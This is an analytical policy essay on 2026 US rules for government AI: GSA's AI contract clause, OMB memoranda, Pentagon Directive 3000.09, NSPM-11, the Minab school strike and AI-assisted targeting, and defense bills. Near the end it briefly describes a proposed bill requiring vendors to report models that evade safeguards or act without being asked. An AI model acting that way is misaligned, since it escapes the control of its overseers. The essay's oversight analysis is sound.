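Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* connects the clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The timing fits, but the clause may not have originated with the break between them. GSA dates its initial draft to January, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into Pentagon contracts that same month.

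### The comments and the June redraft

GSA at first allowed two weeks for comments. Suppliers objected to the draft's scope, its ban on foreign AI components, the license, and the use of an informal process for such a large change. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) reports that GSA then extended the deadline to April 3 and postponed the clause to a later refresh. Tillipman had criticized the draft for a different reason. She agreed that the government had weak exit rights, too little authority to test models and too much dependence on vendors, but argued in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* that GSA had packed buyer protections, operational control, sourcing rules and political conditions into one clause.

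On June 17 GSA published a new version in the Federal Register and asked for another round of comments by August 3. The clause's new title refers to safeguarding data within large language models rather than safeguarding AI systems. GSA also removed the license for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals.

| | March 6 draft | June 17 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Schedule contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | All GSA contracts under which a large language model processes government data, except where the model is embedded in a common commercial product or incidental to the purchase |
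| License | Irrevocable, for any lawful government purpose | Irrevocable, but only for the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and only for commercially available features |
| Refusals | None based on a supplier's discretionary policies, but no duty to retrain | No provision |
| Conflicting commercial terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |
| Changes for a single order | The parties may agree to revise the license and several other parts | Only with the contracting officer's written authorization |
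| Foreign AI | Prohibited, including components | Contractors must "maximize" use of US-controlled models; incidental foreign components allowed if they create no foreign-control risk |
| "Unbiased AI principles" | Contractors must make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Contractors must ensure compliance |
| Costs after termination for bias | Contractor pays reasonable decommissioning costs | The same, but only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem, and up to a cap |

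The June license makes the wording of each order more important. If a civilian agency places an order for a model to summarize letters, it may later want the model to build profiles of residents from purchased location records. The March license would have covered the profiling if it was lawful, but the June license would not, because profiling is outside the scope of the order.

The agency could still write profiling into its next order. Since the clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, a supplier that accepted the order might be unable to rely on its usage policy. The supplier would have to notice the problem beforehand and turn the order down, and a model maker selling through a reseller might never see the order. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) therefore advises AI providers with concerns about use to pay attention to the scope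 of each contract. The June wording does give providers one protection, because an agency entitled only to commercially available features cannot use the license to demand a special version that refuses less.

By August the suppliers were mostly arguing about other issues. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower license and asked for clearer scope, narrower government ownership of data and more time (PSC, 2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a group of companies that sell through GSA, complained in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors only use or integrate someone else's model, so they cannot guarantee its neutrality or make its developer disclose how it works. The coalition wanted the clause to override commercial terms only on the security, integrity and confidentiality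 of government data. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

### The clause in force

GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation at the end of September. It took effect on October 19, but contracting officers could use it earlier and could choose to add it to existing contracts. GSA also set a refresh for November 6 to add the clause to the schedule. Formal rulemaking is still to come.

Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reviews the changes since June and does not mention a return of the broad license or the ban on refusals. The final clause no longer covers AI that contractors use only internally, but it covers document and productivity tools with AI features. Contractors must report within seven days any change that materially weakens a model's guardrails, increases its bias or reduces its truthfulness. The government may suspend use of a model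 at any time. The clause still prevails over conflicting terms of service, as Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains.

GSA also partly retreated on political bias. The June draft prohibited contractors from building "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model. The final text calls for "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity, but lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which it does not define. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worries that officials could use the phrase to reject a supplier whose model gives answers they dislike. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, says the pared-back wording left less opportunity for "political weaponization". These tests give officials some influence over how suppliers design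 models, but do not address whether suppliers can limit what officials do.

*GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, October 27, 2026) reported that federal agencies would get 40 percent off usage charges for Claude, with no minimum purchase. Eight months earlier, GSA had suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service. Anthropic says it has always attached a usage policy to every model. If it still does, GSA is now promoting a product with the kind of restrictions the Pentagon refused.

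### The budget office's rules for agencies

The GSA clause regulates suppliers, while two April 2025 memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget regulate the agencies. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it.

M-25-21 requires agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The agency must test the system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and keep a person able to intervene. Affected people must have a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place and are supposed to stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

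An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular use. The officer must find in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations, and must report the waiver to the budget office. An agency that used AI profiles to decide which residents to investigate would probably have to treat that use as high-impact. But the agency itself decides whether a use is high-impact, and its own official decides whether to grant a waiver.

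Neither memorandum applies to national security systems, a category that includes intelligence, weapons, and military command-and-control systems. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also do not have to list their individual AI uses. These rules therefore do not cover most of the uses at the center of the Anthropic dispute.

The executive branch sets the minimum practices itself, and the budget office can rewrite them, as it did in 2025 when it replaced the Biden administration's versions. The inventories are closer to an outside limit because Congress required them in the Advancing American AI Act, initially for five years. The public can learn from them that a use exists, which may be the first step toward a lawsuit or a hearing. But agencies write their own entries, and listing a use does not prevent it.

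M-25-22 tells agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor, to keep suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent, and to maximize the use of American AI. GSA took much of its clause from this memorandum, but neither memorandum called for a license covering any lawful purpose or a ban on refusals. The March draft also turned the preference for American AI into a prohibition on foreign components, but the June redraft restored "maximize".

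### Why GSA gave up the license

Suppliers had some effect by acting together. Jenner & Block found that the June version visibly addressed the most significant concerns from the first round of comments. The comment process also protected the companies that took part, because competitors could make the same objection in public without any one of them becoming the target. Each company negotiating with the Pentagon, by contrast, had to decide alone, knowing that a rival might sign.

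But pressure does not explain which demands GSA gave up. GSA kept the precedence over commercial terms despite the coalition's objection, and it went ahead with the rule despite Palantir's. It weakened the bias provisions but kept them after suppliers and civil liberties groups criticized them. Tillipman told Will that GSA had limited room to change those provisions, because an executive order requires agencies to buy models that follow "unbiased AI principles". No such order required the broad license for civilian agencies, and GSA did not need the license to protect government data, which was the purpose it emphasized in June.

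The clause's poor drafting made the retreat easier. Its ban on every foreign component would have excluded much ordinary software, including open-source code, so GSA had to rewrite the clause regardless of its view of the license. The courts may also have had some influence, since Judge Lin suspended the president's order against Anthropic on March 26, while the comment period was open.

Most likely, suppliers together persuaded GSA to drop a demand it had little need for, in a clause it already had to fix. That is weak evidence that they could persuade the Pentagon, which wanted the same freedom badly enough to threaten a supplier over it. GSA stopped claiming a general right to ignore suppliers' usage policies, but it did not promise to respect them, and it could reclaim that right with another class deviation.

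## The Pentagon's own rules on autonomous weapons

The executive can change the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, as easily as it can change GSA's purchasing clause. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It lets the military build and use autonomous weapons after testing them and, unless an exemption or waiver applies, after two reviews by senior officials. Contrary to a common belief, it neither bans these weapons nor requires a person to approve each attack.

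### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) separates weapons by who selects the target. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a missile that searches an area for any tank of one model is autonomous even though a person chose the model.

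Both kinds must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and still lacks a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A commander could exercise this judgment by deciding when and where to release the weapon and what it may attack. The directive fits that reading, since it requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator. The phrase can't mean that a person must approve every target, because a weapon that needed such approval would not be autonomous.

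Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The text does not require this for autonomous weapons. The department may be more cautious in practice than the directive requires, but it could stop being so without revising the directive.

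The directive's testing rules are more concrete. The military must test weapons under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts, and must test them again after changes to make sure safety features still work. NOTUS reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The directive sets no pass mark, but it does require developmental and operational tests of whether a weapon's AI is robust.

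Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Emil Michael held the research and engineering post while he negotiated with Anthropic. The officials check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Lawyers must also review the weapon. If its algorithms, missions or targets later change substantially, it needs a new review.

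A program manager cannot ignore these requirements. But every reviewer answers to the secretary of defense, and the directive does not require them to publish their decisions. Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the directive helps the United States continue to develop and acquire autonomous weapons, provided the military follows existing law and its own procedures and ethical principles.

### Exemptions and the waiver

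Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review, though they still go through ordinary approval and testing. Other systems are outside the directive altogether.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon that selects and attacks its own targets | Yes | Yes, twice |
| Weapon that attacks only what an operator selected | Yes | No |
| Operator-supervised defense of a base or crewed ship against incoming missiles | Yes | No |
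| Operator-supervised defense of deployed drones against objects, not people | Yes | No |
| Autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment | Yes | No |
| Autonomous cyber tool, unarmed drone or mine | No | No |
| Software that is not part of a weapon system | No | No |

The exemption for defending bases and ships is easy to justify, because a crew may have only seconds to stop a salvo of missiles. It does not extend to weapons that select people as targets.

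Under a broader provision, any official involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them in "cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to tell Congress. However, legislative text cataloged by the Emerging Technology Observatory calls for notifying Congress within 30 days.

The directive also binds only the Pentagon. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not cover police, border agencies or the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

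### The 2024 list of prohibited uses

In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which covered AI across the military and intelligence agencies. An accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, and from letting AI make a final decision on a person's immigration status. It also required them to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

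Some of the prohibitions added little because they covered only conduct that was already illegal, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech. Others went further. The framework generally barred agencies from using AI to infer a person's emotional state, except for lawful and justified reasons. It also barred them from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack, or to identify whether civilians were present, without rigorous testing and oversight by trained, accountable staff.

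The list lasted less than 20 months. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance", a phrase that almost certainly covers the framework. Under the new memorandum, agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". That wording does not rule out surveillance that is both lawful and authorized. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons or casualty estimates, although Trump ordered a classified annex that might.

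EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum's language on civil liberties as "lip service", but Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a "more cautious, custodial stance". Klare's view has some support, because Trump ordered new testing methods and a governance policy for national security systems. The policy should follow the budget office's rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, so those systems could regain some of the safeguards they lost.

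But the memorandum's least cautious rules concern suppliers. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their staff depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report them to two White House advisers. Hegseth's January demand covered only the Pentagon, but the memorandum also covers the intelligence agencies. It could also affect the filters that OpenAI says it runs and updates, because a filter that blocks a lawful task may count as preventing the system's use.

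The memorandum does much less for the people whom agencies might wrongly monitor because, like many presidential directives, it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. If an agency violated the memorandum's limit on surveillance, a victim would have to rely on the Constitution or a statute.

### The order to rewrite the directive

Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered an annual review of it. The new version must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and must be consistent with the president's policy, which includes faster adoption and reliable, controllable systems. The memorandum contains no instruction to loosen the rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the update could signal a major change.

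Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth asking what the department was considering, and told NOTUS he feared it would move too fast. Michael Horowitz, whom the Biden administration had assigned to update the directive in 2022, was less worried. He trusted the military to want reliable weapons, and said the 2023 text already allowed for new technology. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors a modest update of the definitions.

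Ease of revision is a good argument for keeping such rules inside the department. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI may be out of date within six months, and officials can revise a directive much faster than Congress can amend a statute. But they can remove a safeguard just as fast. How long an internal rule lasts depends mostly on whether successive leaders want it. The phrase about human judgment has stayed in place since 2012 under presidents of both parties, but the 2024 list did not survive the next administration.

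The 2023 directive is probably still in force. On September 16, almost two weeks after the deadline, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited it as the department's policy. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it could have revised the directive without releasing the revision.

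The Pentagon is preparing to use many more drones and robots. In September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to begin operating by October 1, 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners wrote that if Congress does not pass the legislation they want, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Not all of these machines will select their own targets, but those that do will need senior review under the present text. The program will therefore put pressure on a review process that the Pentagon can shorten or waive.

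### Software that proposes targets

Many military uses of frontier AI do not involve an autonomous weapon. A model can search intelligence reports and satellite images, suggest a building as a target and rank it against others. An officer then approves the strike, and a crew launches an ordinary missile. Because of the officer's approval, the strictest part of the directive does not apply to the software.

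The directive applies to the software only if it is part of a weapon system. In that case, the weapon normally counts as semi-autonomous, because the definition expressly includes systems that identify potential targets, alert operators to them and prioritize the ones selected. It is then subject to the rules on testing and human judgment but not to the senior review. The directive relies on a separate Pentagon dictionary to define "weapon system", so it is debatable whether the directive covers a program like the Maven Smart System.

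A supplier's ban on autonomous weapons has much the same gap. Neither Anthropic's limit nor OpenAI's published clause clearly covers a list of targets that a person then approves. Google's terms mention target selection, but only in the weak "should not" wording.

Approval may provide little protection if the officer has no time or means to check the suggestion. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that Maven lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program, reducing hours or days of work to minutes. At a congressional hearing in September, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" and questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time to stop it.

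A slow, fully manual process can also produce wrong targets, and software might catch mistakes that tired analysts miss. The value of human approval depends on whether the person approving a target has information that the software lacks, or at least a reason to doubt the software.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission put the death toll at 157 and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are somewhat higher. At least 120 of the dead were reportedly children.

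The evidence of American responsibility is strong. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the conflict is known to operate. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall separated the two by 2016, according to Amnesty International satellite analysis cited by Air Force Times. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the United States opened a formal investigation in March. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September.

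The military used AI-supported targeting in the war. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit could best strike a target and generated plans of attack. Stanley was describing the campaign in general, not the strike on the school.

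AI's part in choosing the school is much less certain. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. They said human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Semafor's sources also blamed people. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that Claude had apparently not played a decisive role. These accounts can be reconciled, since software may recommend a site because people have left an outdated military label on it.

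The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed years before the strike that the site had changed and wrote a note, but the military's systems were not connected and the note was missed. Someone could also have checked for bad data by comparing old satellite images with new ones, but Semafor's experts did not know whether anyone had asked for that.

In September, Bloomberg reported that an internal Pentagon review blamed the strike on an Iranian school on flawed intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline of a newsletter's summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), mentions only the last of these four causes. According to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026), some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent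 intelligence. Palantir, which supplies Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. If this account is accurate, those staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it had promised.

All of this comes from unnamed officials describing a review that the Pentagon has not released. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. The executive therefore controls both the targeting rules and most of the evidence about whether its staff followed them. The 2024 restriction on using AI to identify civilians was apparently still in force on the day of the strike, but the public cannot tell whether anyone used AI for that purpose or, if so, who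 supervised it.

David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. If he is right, no autonomous weapon was involved, and the directive would not have required a senior review even if AI had proposed the target. Amodei said that using Claude in such a strike would not have violated Anthropic's limits.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Using AI this way may be sensible, since software can compare images well. But the earlier problem will recur if staff again assume the software has checked something it hasn't.

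### Human oversight in software purchasing

Targeting software can avoid the senior review, but officials might still insist on human oversight when they buy it. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the Pentagon's standard process for buying software makes them do so. They devised a hypothetical program in which AI combines images, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a human operator. They then followed it through the planning stage of that process and compared it with an ordinary flight-planning program.

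For each of five concerns, the researchers looked for documents that told the program's staff what to write down, who was responsible and when to stop for a decision. They rated the guidance explicit, partial or absent. They rated human oversight partial because the guidance covers accountability and intended uses, but the purchasing process has no review gate or standard criteria for oversight. A program could therefore finish its planning without anyone having to decide whether the operator will have enough time and information to reject a bad recommendation. They rated only testing explicit, but the detailed advice on testing AI is in supplementary documents that an office might overlook.

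One of the two researchers assigned all the ratings, so another expert might have rated some differently. Their list of principal documents also omits Directive 3000.09, which requires human judgment and legal review for weapons. Including it might have improved the rating, but this program would still have lacked the missing gate, because the directive exempts weapons from senior review when an operator selects the targets.

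The study assessed only written guidance, and a careful program office may do more than the documents require. Its findings may also fit Maven poorly. Lugo and Davis studied a program that the military would develop and maintain itself, but they note that the Pentagon increasingly obtains AI through large commercial licenses, including its contracts with Palantir.

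## Congress and the annual defense act

The secretary of defense can rewrite Directive 3000.09 alone, but only Congress can repeal a statute. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell lawmakers more about autonomous weapons. In June 2026, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed adding limits on military AI to the act for fiscal 2027. The House Armed Services Committee released a negotiated text, which was then still a bill, on December 8.

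### Five tools

Congress can withhold money, prohibit a use, send an outside inspector, demand reports, or order the Pentagon to write a policy. The table lists these tools from hardest to easiest for the executive to avoid, with examples from the U.S. Senate committee's bill, *S. 4784* (2026).

| Tool | Example in the Senate committee's bill | How the executive could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on funds | No money to cut US forces in South Korea below 28,500 until 60 days after the secretary certifies that the cut serves national security | Issue the certification and wait |
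| Prohibition | No use of AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon | Rely on an exception, interpret the words narrowly or break the rule in secret |
| Outside inspector | The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reviews troop changes in Europe with access to internal memoranda and dissenting views | Delay the documents or ignore the findings |
| Required report | Yearly reports until 2037 on how the Pentagon applies the new rules on autonomous weapons | Report late, say little or classify the details |
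| Required policy | Regulations within 180 days on human control over the use of force | Write a weak policy |

Whether a spending limit or an outright ban works better depends on what Congress wants to stop. Withholding money works best against something expensive, such as a new weapon. But a model already running on the Pentagon's servers can take on a new task at almost no extra cost, so a ban may restrict the use of AI more than a spending limit would.

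Officials can easily send Congress reports that contain little information. Hegseth's letters to Congress about Anthropic were incomplete, and a judge was able to hold that against him only because the company had sued.

The committee attached no funding condition to its rules on autonomous weapons, though it used money as pressure elsewhere in the bill. The bill would withhold funds until the Pentagon reported on and revised its software purchasing process. It would also limit travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Emil Michael held during the Anthropic dispute.

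### The act for fiscal 2026

Section 1061 of the defense act that Congress passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the senior review under Directive 3000.09. According to Lawfare, it also lets lawmakers see the department's legal analysis.

The reporting requirement lets Congress ask why a weapon skipped review, but doesn't let it block the waiver. It also leaves out much of the military's AI. Software that proposes targets for an officer to approve needs no senior review, so the Pentagon has no waiver to report.

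The act also created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials. According to the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), the committee is to set policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI and reducing its risks. Its remit includes artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The committee must also track the progress of American and adversary developers, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that says it helped shape the provision. The committee may well improve the department's planning, but it is not an outside limit, because its members work for the department whose policy they are writing.

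Two other requirements have the same weakness. The Pentagon must develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses and guidelines for buying new ones. Under section 6602, each intelligence agency must track qualities of its AI such as effectiveness, safety and fairness. That section does at least apply to agencies whose most sensitive systems are exempt from the White House budget office's AI rules.

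Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, expected the act to affect for decades how the military and intelligence agencies use AI. Any such effect will probably come from the money and institutions the act provides, since its AI provisions forbid very little. One section on restricted foreign AI required the secretary only to "consider issuing" some of the guidance it described. The Senate committee's 2027 bill would change those words to "issue".

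### The Senate committee's rules on weapons

Several Democratic senators introduced bills on military AI in early June 2026. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on June 4. Four days later, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the bill that the committee mostly followed. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's Republican majority accepted the Coons-Reed text into its draft of the defense act, along with substantial parts of Kelly's bill.

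The committee approved the whole defense bill on June 10 by 18 votes to 9. The committee and six of its seven subcommittees met in closed session, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The public knows what the senators agreed to on AI, but the closed sessions left little public evidence of what they traded for it.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly wanted people to retain authority over lethal force. The committee's bill requires that weapons let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility", which it defines as the ability to understand the situation in which the weapon operates, supervise and stop it, and make sure its use is legal. But it requires the ability to supervise and stop the weapon only "when appropriate given system design", so a missile that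 nobody can recall after launch might still meet the requirement.

Most of the rules are in section 1647, which would write much of Directive 3000.09's review process into law and is in some respects stricter than the directive. Most importantly, it would also cover AI that helps the military validate a target, decide whether to attack it or plan the attack. Validation includes checking what a target is and whether the military may lawfully strike it. Software that performed this check would need a review before prototyping or formal development and another before use, even if an officer approved every strike.

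That would help with one problem reported after the strike on the school in Minab, which was that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. A reviewer would have to ask whether the software did so and whether its users understood its limits. But software that only suggests places to look at and leaves validation to people might still escape review. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) warned in July that important gaps remained in Congress's efforts to protect civilians.

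Approvals would expire after three years, and systems that had been exempt under the directive would need a fresh review unless the new law exempted them too. Weapons would have to record, as far as practicable, how they selected targets and what their operators did. The Pentagon would also collect reports of malfunctions and near misses centrally, following the model of aviation safety. These would include cases where a system chose a target against its commander's intent, even if nobody fired. Operators could report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal.

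The clearest limit in the bill is the ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The ban does not cover letting AI choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to forbid in her own bill on June 2.

Section 1647 is looser than the directive in other respects. The directive requires three officials' approval at each stage, while the bill requires approval only from the under secretary for research and engineering, or someone else the secretary picks, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Pentagon could keep its stricter procedure, but the law would not require it to.

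The bill's definition of an autonomous weapon is also narrower. Under the bill, a weapon is not autonomous merely because it homes in on "a target class designated by a human operator", which seems to describe the tank-seeking missile that counts as autonomous under the directive. Another clause exempts only weapons guided to an individual target that a person has chosen, so the senators may not have meant to create the broader exemption. Weapons that an operator can override still count as autonomous. Operator-supervised weapons also count as autonomous under S. 4656, a separate bill, so assigning someone to watch a weapon would not by itself exempt it.

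The bill finally defines the directive's vague phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" by naming two levels, which depend on how much harm a weapon could do if it malfunctioned. Weapons at the more dangerous level must undergo all required tests, but neither level specifies what a person has to decide. The Pentagon would therefore still largely determine what is appropriate, which weakens the bill's ban on lethal force by an autonomous weapon that lacks appropriate human judgment.

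Under the broadest exception, which comes near the end, nothing in the section may prevent the "rapid development and deployment" of military AI in a national security crisis, a conflict or a war. The Pentagon could have invoked that clause throughout the Iran war. The clause does not require anyone to declare an emergency or sign anything, whereas a waiver under the directive at least needs the deputy secretary's approval. By its own terms, the section is also temporary, lasting until the technology needs less oversight, but it has no end date.

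Section 1653, a shorter companion provision, directs the Pentagon to issue regulations that keep every use of force under an identifiable human chain of command. It requires exercises that test for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. It also requires weapons to comply with Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", so the secretary could change part of what the law requires by rewriting the directive.

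### The ban on monitoring people in the United States

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the Senate bill would forbid using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The clause is much narrower, because it applies to activity "not otherwise permissible under the Constitution" and exempts anything done in accordance with the law.

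A defense ministry could therefore still use AI to build profiles of residents from purchased location records wherever the law allows it. The clause applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", a phrase probably meant to cover data from brokers. The phrase prohibits nothing that is now legal, but it would matter if a court decided that the Constitution restricts such purchases.

The clause may not even cover ordinary surveillance software. Section 1647 ends by limiting its requirements to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. Read literally, that excludes a program that only compiles profiles. A court might decide that the senators could not have intended a surveillance ban that covers no surveillance programs, but the text would support the Pentagon's lawyers. The same limit would apply to the privacy assessments the section requires for AI that uses protected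 personal data.

The Senate clause gives Anthropic nothing beyond existing law. Even OpenAI's March amendment, which mentions purchased data, is arguably stronger. The Arms Control Association found the committee's surveillance protections less specific than those in other Democratic senators' proposals, so the committee had stronger language to choose from.

### The House bill and the December text

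The House had different priorities. MeriTalk reports that the House bill would create a framework for more quickly approving AI models and adding them to the Pentagon's shared platforms, as well as a program to track and fix AI failures and vulnerabilities. The House Armed Services Committee also included an update to the Pentagon's policy on autonomy. ARI complained that the bill did nothing to strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons.

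The House provisions suited Hegseth's plan to field new models within 30 days of release. The Senate bill would also encourage adoption, by making it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable and by establishing a command for robotic and autonomous systems. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both bills as partly an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy, after arguments about the Iran war and the firing of senior officers. On AI, that description fits the Senate bill better than the House bill.

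The House passed its bill, but the full Senate had apparently not passed one by mid-October, since *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's. A provision in the committee's bill therefore had the support of a committee majority, but not necessarily of the full Senate.

The House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the act on December 8, according to Marcia Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) combines defense policy with an intelligence authorization act and several unrelated laws. Its research title includes requirements for autonomy in unmanned ships and a trial of automated tools to protect the data in AI systems. It also includes a section on deputy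 directors for the Pentagon's operational testing office and access to that office's annual reports. That section could matter for AI because the Senate committee wanted the same office to oversee the testing of autonomous weapons.

The negotiators were free to change or drop anything in the Senate committee's June bill, so the rules on human judgment, nuclear launch and domestic monitoring may not have survived. If Congress enacts section 1647 as the committee wrote it, the rules will become section 4577 of title 10 of the US Code. On December 8 the act still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature to become law.

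### Bills that watch the supplier

Members of Congress have also proposed detailed duties for companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). These companies would have to disclose their security practices and who has access to their model weights, and report when a model had evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked.

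A company would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report an important vulnerability or worrying behavior in a model. It would have to certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate. Banks emphasized spies and insider threats, while Gillibrand said the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails".

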